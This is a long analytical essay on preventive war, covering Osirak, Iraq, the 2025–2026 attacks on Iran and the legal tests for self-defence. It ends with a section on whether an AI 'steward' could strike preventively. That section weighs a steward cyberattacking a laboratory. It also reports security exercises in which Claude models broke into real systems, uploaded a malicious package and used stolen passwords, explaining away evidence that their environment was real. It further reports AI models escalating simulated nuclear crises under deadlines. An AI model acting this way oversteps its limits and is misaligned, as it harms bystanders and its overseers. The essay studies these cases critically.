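Fearon's argument explains why a state might be tempted to attack but does little to justify attacking. The stronger state in his example fights to avoid a worse bargain over an oil field, not because it expects an invasion. That motive is close to those behind the balance-of-power wars that Walzer rejected.

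States also resist the temptation to wage preventive war more often than one might expect. Mueller and colleagues discuss Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's growing industry and better railways would soon make it too strong to defeat. Some historians think they used that summer's crisis as a pretext to fight while they still could. But Russia had been weaker for years before that, and Germany had not attacked, partly because it feared that looking like an aggressor would drive other countries into a hostile alliance. Preemptive wars are rarer still. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three between 1815 and the 1990s, the latest in 1967.

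### Attacking without proof

In Fearon's example, both sides can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to arm, which it may be able to hide. If everyone could see such decisions, there would be peace, because the threat of a preventive war would deter states from arming. But a state that might succeed in arming secretly may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

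In a simplified version of the argument, a strike leaves the stronger state 10 units worse off, and a rival with a secret bomb would leave it 100 units worse off. Striking and not striking are then equally bad for the stronger state when the chance that the rival is arming is 10 per cent. If it never struck at that level of suspicion, rivals would arm more often, and if it always struck, they would have no reason to try. So it strikes some of the time, and nine out of ten of those strikes hit a state that was not arming. If strikes become less harmful to the attacker or more effective, the share of mistakes rises, because the attacker needs less suspicion to act.

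Debs and Monteiro use Iraq as their example. The United States expected to defeat Iraq easily and could not rule out a hidden weapons programme, so, they argue, it could rationally attack without conclusive evidence. This explains well how a powerful state can come to attack an unarmed one without lying or misreading the evidence, but it is less convincing as an account of March 2003. By then inspectors were working in Iraq and could have provided much of the openness that prevents war in the model, if the United States had let them continue.

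### The Soviet Union and China

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *Historical Trends on Preemption* recounts that Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others argued before then that the United States should fight Stalin's Soviet Union while it still had this monopoly, just as other countries should have fought Hitler earlier. Mueller and colleagues found that many American opponents of such a war talked more about their moral revulsion at the idea than about the destruction it could cause. In a major 1950 policy paper, American officials said they were willing to preempt a Soviet attack but described preventive war as generally unacceptable to Americans.

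The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Many American officials thought Mao Zedong was more reckless than the Soviet leaders, and their successors would see Saddam in a similar way. In 1963 Kennedy sounded out the Soviet government about stopping the Chinese programme, but it showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China carried out its first test a month later, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

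Neither country has ever used a nuclear weapon in war. If American leaders had followed the one-per-cent rule, they would have had grounds to attack both, and a war against the Soviet Union would probably have killed millions of people.

But these cases do not prove that waiting was safe. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the overall risk of such a war was 30 per cent, the world had a 70 per cent chance of getting through the Cold War without one, compared with 99 per cent if the risk was 1 per cent. The peaceful outcome is only about 1.4 times likelier at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk was low. It does show that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union or China was not certain to attack.

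### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began to operate. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* counts the raid a success by that measure. On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

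For a long time people cited Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as the best example of a preventive strike that worked. They argued that without it, the American-led coalition would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 war. Cheney, the secretary of defense during that war, later gave David Ivri, who had commanded the Israeli air force at the time of the raid, a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor with a note of thanks.

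Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

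Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to gain experience, not to make plutonium for weapons. That experience would help if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor without international monitoring. So the Israelis had some reason to be suspicious, but they had more time to act than they thought. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the later programme, though nobody could have counted on them in 1981.

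Braut-Hegghammer thinks the effect of a strike depends on how advanced a country's nuclear program is. A state with little nuclear technology may find it too expensive to start again. A state that knows how to make nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. In 2011 she warned that attacking Iran could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Israel and the United States tested that prediction by attacking Iran in 2025 and 2026.

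Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is one of the more hopeful cases. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, and a few years later Islamic State captured much of the surrounding region. Supporters can fairly say the raid kept a reactor out of the group's hands, although nobody foresaw that danger in 2007. Chance played a large part in the outcomes of both Israeli raids, so neither helps much in predicting how another would turn out.

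Luban's point that nobody can check the forecast behind a preventive war also applies to single strikes. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, Israel's raid on Osirak helped bring about the programme that had taken Iraq close to a bomb by 1991. Anyone who learned of that programme in 1991 could easily have mistaken it for evidence that Israel had been right about Saddam all along.

Political incentives make this worse. Leaders will face an inquiry and grieving families if they fail to stop a real attack, but they may never learn that a site they bombed was harmless. Iraq in 2003 was unusual because the invaders occupied the whole country and could search it for weapons.

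### What the Iraq war cost

Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles press reports and official records, has documented roughly 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion. It misses unreported deaths and excludes people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed. A household survey by Amy Hagopian and colleagues, published in 2013, estimated that Iraq had about 405,000 more deaths by 2011 than it would otherwise have suffered, more than 60 per cent of them from violence. The uncertainty range was wide, from 48,000 to 751,000. Almost 4,500 American service members also died over the same period.

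Neta Crawford, whose conditions for preemption the strict theorists share, also co-founded a research project on the costs of America's wars. In 2023 she estimated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria, and that the total would reach $2.9 trillion with future care for veterans. Shortly before the invasion, the White House budget director had suggested that the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Crawford's figure covers more, including interest on debt and the later campaign against Islamic State, but even a much narrower count would far exceed the original estimate.

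The decision rule counts everyone who would have lived without the war, including those killed by insurgents and militias, who did much of the killing after 2003. The survey's estimate was meant to allow for deaths that would have occurred anyway, so it addresses the objection from supporters of the war that Saddam would have gone on killing Iraqis and that sanctions were harming them too.

If the war killed 400,000 people and the chance of an attack had been the 18 per cent in Barnes and Stoll's example, the war would have been worth fighting only if the attack would have killed more than 2.2 million people. This assumes the war was certain to prevent the attack. A single terrorist nuclear bomb would probably kill far fewer people than that, even in a large city.

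It would be unfair to judge Bush and Blair's decision by these figures, which they did not know in 2003, but they had reason to expect that the war might go badly. Before the invasion, officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq. The Chilcot inquiry therefore disagreed with Blair's testimony that nobody could have known beforehand how difficult the aftermath would be.

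## Whether Iraq became a precedent: the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Other governments could hardly borrow the formal case for invading Iraq, because it depended on Security Council resolutions about Iraq, but they could borrow the Bush doctrine's reasoning that a state may strike a hostile government before that government has the weapons to threaten anyone. The attacks on Iran are the best evidence of whether they did, and whether other states accepted it. Iran had no nuclear weapon when Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again in 2026, largely over the possibility that it would build one.

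### The Bethlehem Principles

President Obama's lawyers dropped the Bush administration's broadest claims but kept a flexible idea of imminence. Their version closely follows one of the Bethlehem Principles, a set of proposed rules on self-defence that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. Under Principle 8, a government deciding whether an attack is imminent considers:

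- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is
- how probable the attack is
- whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would do if nobody stopped it
- whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to bystanders

Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, used the same list in a speech in 2016. The list resembles the factors in Bybee's memorandum on Iraq, and the American law professor Jack Goldsmith thought Egan's position virtually equivalent to the Bush doctrine. Bethlehem disagreed. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* supports him, noting that Obama used force against groups like al-Qaeda, which had already attacked the United States, while Bush also claimed a right to strike enemies that had never attacked. This difference matters because a past attack provides evidence of intent that a forecast cannot.

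Bethlehem wrote his principles to address attacks by armed groups, which are harder to deter than states, but lawyers later applied Principle 8 to Iran.

### Schmitt's last-window test

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, had proposed the last-window test in 2003. He thought it absurd for the law to make a state take the first hit, but he would let it strike early only at its last chance to stop an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur". He set three conditions:

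1. Intent: the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attack.
2. Capability: the enemy is able to carry out the attack.
3. Last opportunity: the threatened state must act now or lose its ability to defend itself effectively.

Schmitt calls force preventive if any condition is missing, and he thinks it is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. On this version of the test, self-defence could not have justified the invasion of Iraq, because nobody had shown that Saddam had decided to attack and the inspectors were still at work.

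Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 clearly failed the test, because Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia and there was no attack to preempt. Schmitt wrote that Russia's action was "at best" preventive and more accurately "pure aggression". President Vladimir Putin claimed self-defence under Article 51. In the same speech he complained that the West had invaded Iraq without any legal grounds, but this was a criticism of the West rather than a legal argument for his own war. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5.

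### Israel's attack in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear and missile sites and killing senior commanders. The United States later joined the attack and bombed nuclear facilities. The fighting lasted twelve days.

The evidence about Iran's capability was much better than it had been for Iraq. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had tracked Iran's uranium for years. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. On 12 June the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations to cooperate with inspectors.

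In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, reported that American agencies still assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons more openly, which probably encouraged those who wanted them. The agencies' assessment was an obstacle to the case for war, unlike their 2002 assessment of Iraq, which had exaggerated the threat.

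Alternatives to force also remained. President Donald Trump had given Iran sixty days to make a deal, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first, two days before another round of talks. Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

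Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The wording is close to Schmitt's, but Israel meant the last chance to stop a weapons programme, as with Osirak, rather than the last chance to stop an attack.

### Schmitt against Heller

Three days after the first strikes, Schmitt concluded in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that there was a "colorable", or plausible, legal argument both for Israel and against it. He conceded that the attack failed the traditional test of imminence and could pass the last-window test only on a "somewhat liberal interpretation" of each condition.

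On intent, Schmitt cited Khamenei's repeated calls for Israel's destruction and argued that a government that makes such threats should bear the risk that others believe them. On capability, he accepted that Iran had no bomb, but thought it reasonable to count one that Iran was likely to acquire soon, because Iran might assemble it quickly and in secret, then store it deep underground. He was less sure that this was Israel's last opportunity to defend itself, because diplomacy might still have worked. He also thought, citing Principle 8, that a state facing destruction deserves more leeway.

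Kevin Jon Heller, another scholar of international law, replied in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*, published on Opinio Juris, that Schmitt had loosened his own test. When Schmitt condemned Russia in 2022, he had listed the capability to mount an armed attack as essential, but he now accepted the prospect of acquiring that capability as enough. Heller argues that under the older condition, Schmitt would have had to call the Israeli and American strikes preventive and unlawful.

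Heller also asks how soon "near-term" is, and how well protected a weapon must be before a state may attack early. If the answer depends on what the attacker's bombs can reach, a state with weak bombs could strike sooner than one with powerful bombs.

He does not think any version of the test is law. He counts at most four states that support it: Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". That declaration, like the movement's 2024 one, required little of its members, and they were not voting on Schmitt's three conditions. But four states are still far too few to change customary law.

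Heller concentrates on capability, but the case for intent seems even weaker. A government that has not decided to build a bomb cannot have irrevocably decided to use one. Iran had shown that it was willing to attack Israel by firing missiles at it twice in 2024, but a nuclear attack would invite a far more destructive reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 50 per cent chance that Iran would decide to build a bomb, an 80 per cent chance that it would succeed, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then use the bomb on Israel. The chance of a nuclear attack would be 4 per cent. Someone who weighs probability against harm, as Bybee did with Iraq, might still think that enough for a strike, but such an attack would be far from almost certain.

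### The war of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Khachatryan writes in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that close to 900 strikes in the first twelve hours killed Khamenei and much of the military command. The American government said it meant to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons.

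The legal case for attacking Iran was weaker than it had been in June 2025. Even Schmitt had written with two colleagues, before the war began, that no similar justification now existed. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen point out one reason in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*. The 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear programme, so an Iranian bomb was further off. American officials gave several reasons for the war, which were not very consistent with one another.

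On the first day of the 2026 attacks, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, described to the Security Council 47 years of Iranian hostility and terrorism, which he seemed to treat as a series of armed attacks. Iran's allies killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, and the United States holds Iran responsible for at least 600 American deaths in Iraq. Some lawyers accept that many smaller attacks can add up to one armed attack. But self-defence has to stop an attack, and using force in response to one that has ended is a reprisal, which international law forbids.

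Trump said of the Iranians that "they were going to attack first", but the White House did not mention an imminent attack in its report to Congress on 2 March. That same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about its behaviour. His argument is preventive because it is about a coming shift in power, like the one in Fearon's example of the oil field.

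Rubio also said that the United States struck Iran first to reduce its own losses, because it expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to respond by attacking American forces. Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli law professor, examines this claim in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. The claim doubles the usual uncertainty because it depends on two predictions, that Israel would attack and that Iran would then hit American bases.

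Lieblich's main objection would hold even if both predictions were certain. He imagines that Isabella is about to attack Ira, who threatens to shoot Usa if Isabella attacks. Usa may have a case for stopping Ira first if she has nothing to do with the quarrel, at least if Isabella's attack is lawful. But if she is helping Isabella, she must instead withdraw her help and use any influence she has to stop the attack. The United States had planned the attack with Israel for months and was Israel's main arms supplier, so it could not claim self-defence against the consequences. Trump contradicted Rubio's account within hours, and Rubio later retreated from it.

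State Department lawyers argued in a memorandum of 21 April, available as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), that the February attack needed no new justification because it continued an existing conflict. They wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" and argued that it had been at war with Iran since June 2025 at the latest. In their view, the ceasefire that month was only a pause, because nobody had agreed to end the war and all sides were preparing for more fighting.

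This argument, like the revival argument of 2003, treats a new campaign as the continuation of an older war. But in 2003 the United States could at least cite the Security Council's authorization of the older war, and it had no such authorization for force against Iran.

The memorandum also draws on Egan's remark that a state fighting an armed group need not show before every action that another attack is imminent. The lawyers extended this to a war between states. Schmitt had rejected a similar argument about Israel in 2025. He thought that when a conflict changes significantly after a lull, a state must show again that its force is necessary and proportionate. By February 2026 the lull had lasted eight months. The memorandum's reasoning may also be circular, because if the strikes of June 2025 were unlawful, the United States cannot use the conflict they started to excuse a second attack.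 The lawyers tried to avoid this problem by tracing the conflict back to Iranian attacks between 2019 and 2024.

As in 2003, the American government included the preventive argument but based its formal case on something else. It wrote in a footnote that the last effective chance to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon", but offered this only as context.

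### Dunlap's defence of the war

Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, defends the 2026 war in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He accepts the argument from an ongoing conflict but thinks the war would be defensible even without it.

Thirteen years earlier, Dunlap had concluded that the evidence against Iran was not strong enough to justify a strike. He now points to Iran's highly enriched uranium and to a looser understanding of imminence among lawyers. He also argues that the timing was unusually good because Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2025, so pilots could bomb more accurately and kill fewer civilians, and because Iran was trying to buy replacements from China and Russia.

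This helps to explain the timing, but it doesn't show that Iran was about to attack. An enemy's weakness is an advantage, which is not enough to justify an attack under Webster's formula. Almost any rival rebuilding its defences will present a similar opportunity. Dunlap's argument is better as a reply to those who would wait, since a later war might kill more people, but it assumes a later war would have happened.

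Dunlap's last justification is humanitarian. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and one human rights activist put the number at 20,000 to 30,000 over two nights. Dunlap compares the situation in Iran with Kosovo, where many people thought NATO's intervention was illegal but legitimate. He admits that no settled rule allows such interventions without the Security Council's approval.

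To justify the war on humanitarian grounds, the attackers would have to show that it was likely to protect other people, since bombing in late February could not save those who had died in January. The aims in the State Department's memorandum concerned weapons and security forces, not the protection of Iranian civilians.

### Why governments were milder than lawyers

Most international lawyers who wrote about the 2026 attack thought it illegal. Governments were much more divided, as Shany and Cohen describe. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands declined to judge its legality but sympathised with its aims. Spain, China and Russia condemned it, and Italy later rejected its legality. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

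Shany and Cohen attribute some of the mild reaction to friendship with the United States and dislike of Iran. They also think Iran had lost much of its standing by killing protesters and threatening its neighbours. Many governments seem to have thought the attack "illegal but legitimate". Belgium's foreign minister came close to saying so when he acknowledged that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security.

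The two professors also see signs of an older idea, that no law can stop a state from protecting its own existence. They sympathize with Israel's difficulty, since the Security Council had done little about a government that called for Israel's destruction. They had defended the June 2025 attack as part of Israel's response to continuing attacks by Iran's allies. But they warn that governments could easily abuse a right of self-preservation, and would prefer international bodies to deal with such threats before they become existential.

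Whether Iraq became a precedent depends more on what governments said about the law than on how angry they were. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect", which is not a claim that the law permits preventive war. The reactions suggest that a powerful state can now attack first with milder diplomatic consequences than Israel faced for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but they do not show that most states have accepted the Bush doctrine.

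On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking Jordan and the Gulf states but did not mention the American and Israeli attack that had started the war. Khachatryan blames the American veto for this omission and does not read it as approval. He accepts that Iran could lawfully attack Israeli and American forces in response, but not that it could lawfully bomb a gas complex in Abu Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai.

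### What happened to Iran's nuclear programme

Reuters reports that the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. Nuclear facilities were hit again in 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

But the attacks also ended most outside knowledge of the programme. As of November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, which they would normally check every month. They did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. They did inspect the Bushehr power station in September, but its reactor runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

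Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran is legally obliged to admit inspectors, but it has reason to fear that their findings would help its enemies choose targets. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that its own knowledge has gaps.

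The bombed sites in Iran are not being inspected, so there are no findings that could lower suspicions, unlike in Iraq in early 2003. Debs and Monteiro expect a powerful state to attack without proof in a situation close to this one. Braut-Hegghammer's warning also remains untested, because nobody outside Iran can say whether the attacks have slowed an existing effort to build a bomb or prompted Iran to start one.

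Assessments of the wider war are mostly unfavourable. Lance Gordon, whose assessment is one of the more hopeful, thinks the strikes have limited Iran's military power indefinitely and compares the result with the containment of Iraq after 1991 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The comparison is only partly reassuring, because that containment ended in an invasion after twelve years. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) finds that the war has neither brought down the regime nor forced it to capitulate. Defense Priorities, a research group that favours American military restraint, argues that the war failed to end the nuclear programme and showed Iran how much leverage it gains by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. By November, Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, thought the United States was losing despite winning nearly every engagement.

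*No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) reports that by June the war had killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and hold sixty days of talks on a full settlement. In July Iran struck three tankers, the United States resumed bombing, and Trump reimposed a naval blockade. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

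Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that Iran would return to talks if Washington accepted its conditions, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026). In November Trump had called the deal Iran wanted unacceptable. Araghchi also complained that the Americans had repeatedly betrayed negotiations by starting a war or breaking agreements. He has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but Israel did attack two days before scheduled talks in 2025, and the United States then joined the attack. If Iran now doubts that an agreement would protect it, diplomacy will be a weaker alternative the next time someone proposes striking first.

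## Whether an AI steward could escape the objections

The governments that attacked Iraq and Iran were frightened, had a stake in the outcome and could see only part of what the other side was doing. An AI steward might have none of these weaknesses. It might predict dangers better than any intelligence agency and stop them without bombs. If the objections to preventive force are really objections to poor judgement and crude weapons, a good enough steward would escape them.

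Nobody has built an AI steward, so most claims about one are inference. But there is now some evidence about how well AI systems forecast and how they behave under pressure.

### The case for acting early

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing and at cooperating with one another.

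Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail because a few people would use the bomb whatever happened to them. He thinks that more than one person in a million may be like this, which means over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The police would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing.

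To show what that might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behaviour and officers decide whether to intervene. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He also imagines governments locking up anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to destroy a city. This is Cheney's rule applied to individuals, and 99 out of 100 people at that threshold would be innocent. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

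Bostrom does not recommend any of this. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers, which include a world government that falls into the wrong hands and keeps power permanently. For biological threats, he also suggests much milder steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers.

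Some people who worry about AI itself have imagined that the first developers of a very powerful system could take a single decisive step to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act". His usual example is destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips companies use to train AI. He offers it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. Any such act would be preventive, because most of the people it stopped would not be about to cause a disaster.

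A defender of stewards would add that a state at war has to kill people to stop a threat it has little evidence of, whereas a steward might notice one suspicious order and have it cancelled.

### A pathogen five years away

Suppose a steward predicts that a private laboratory, which now makes vaccines, will build and release a catastrophic pathogen in five years. It puts the probability at 20 per cent and expects a million deaths if it happens. It has four options:

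1. Warn the laboratory's directors, its funders and the government.
2. Persuade the government to send inspectors.
3. Block the last step. The laboratory will eventually need a particular stretch of DNA, and the steward can get the supplier to refuse the order.
4. Disable the laboratory now by wrecking its equipment in a cyberattack.

Whether the steward should take the fourth option and disable the laboratory depends on how reliably the supplier's refusal would stop the pathogen. Suppose the loss of the vaccines would cause 2,000 deaths. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the laboratory would save an expected 200,000 lives, so it looks easily justified by the rule applied earlier to wars. But the steward could also wait and rely on the refusal. If the refusal works 99.5 per cent of the time, the expected toll of waiting is 1,000 deaths, half the toll of disabling the laboratory. If it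 works only 98 per cent of the time, the expected toll is 4,000, and disabling the laboratory is better.

The two options are equal when the refusal is 99 per cent reliable. That is a demanding standard, and it rises with the possible harm. If the steward thought the danger only 2 per cent likely, however, a refusal that worked 90 per cent of the time would be enough.

These figures leave out what the steward could learn by waiting. The steward estimates an 80 per cent chance that the laboratory will never build the pathogen. Four years of warnings and inspections would probably show whether the laboratory was going to build it, and the steward could still disable the laboratory in the fifth year. A cyberattack now might also fail, because the staff might start again in secret, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak.

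Under the last-window test, the right moment to act depends on what the actor can do. A steward that can cancel an order an hour before it ships can wait until then. A more capable system should therefore usually wait longer. Its foresight also gives it earlier warning, so it has more time to try milder measures and less excuse for skipping them.

Greater ability does not always help, though. If the laboratory is about to publish a recipe that anyone could follow, the last chance to stop the danger comes before publication, even if the first attack is ten years away. A steward may also foresee a danger it cannot stop later, for example because the supplier is in a country that ignores its warnings.

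The threat may also improve as fast as the steward does, most obviously if the threat is another AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research and design their own successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year, and people who lost control during that year might not be able to regain it. If the steward waited for the last step, its opponent might overtake it first.

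These exceptions are real, but a steward would be relying on its own forecast when it claimed one.

### False alarms

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

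An AI steward that was very good at forecasting could prevent many mistakes. But because real threats are rare, it would need a very low rate of false alarms, and its forecasting results on ordinary questions are weak evidence of how often it would wrongly predict a catastrophe.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related complaint. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its examples support the complaint. One question that was supposed to require human-like judgement from AI was whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Good Judgment says its clients instead ask about new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data, and the pathogen case is of that kind.

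Forecasts of very unlikely events are also hard to check. Suppose a steward gives each of 300 laboratories a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, when the true figure is 3 in 1,000. There is still about a 40 per cent chance that none of them has a disaster, in which case the steward's record will look perfect. Each batch of five-year forecasts also takes five years to test.

The steward must also predict the effects of its own actions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. About a year before he wrote, researchers tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

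Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. Suppose outbreaks are more common near laboratories that the authorities have shut down. Shutdowns might cause outbreaks, perhaps because angry scientists carry on in secret, or the authorities might have shut down the laboratories that were already dangerous. The steward needs to know which explanation is right to predict what would happen if it disabled a particular laboratory. Alexander reports that researchers are testing AI on such causal questions with a strategy game, where, unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

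Forecasts of AI progress have been particularly poor. According to Alexander, both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. A steward that similarly underestimated a rival AI project would act too late. If its designers lowered the threshold for action to compensate, it would attack more harmless projects.

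### Self-serving judgement

An AI steward would not have to win elections, protect oil fields or explain to families why it had failed to stop an attack, so in those respects its judgement could be better than a president's. But it would have a task, and recent evidence suggests that a task can bias how an AI system interprets its surroundings.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

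Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but seems to have read it differently when a correct reading would have meant stopping. When the researchers reran the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm but still carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

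A second model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that someone had built a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake, but it continued in most reruns from points in the same incident.

Analysts made a similar mistake when they took Iraq's empty warehouses as proof of good hiding places. Both they and the models kept a conclusion despite evidence that should have changed it, though the models explained away signs of danger and the analysts explained away signs of safety. This suggests that a steward told to prevent catastrophes could take a lack of visible activity at a laboratory as a sign that it was hiding something.

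The incidents do not support much broader conclusions. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. Anthropic also found that this kind of biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models.

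The experiment with separate copies suggests a safeguard in which operators give the evidence to fresh copies, with no task to finish, before a steward acts. That might remove the bias of being halfway through a job, but not the errors that all copies share from their training. Because of those shared errors, agreement among a thousand copies may be little better evidence than the judgment of one, just as several reports from Curveball were little better than one.

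Deadlines are another source of bias. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

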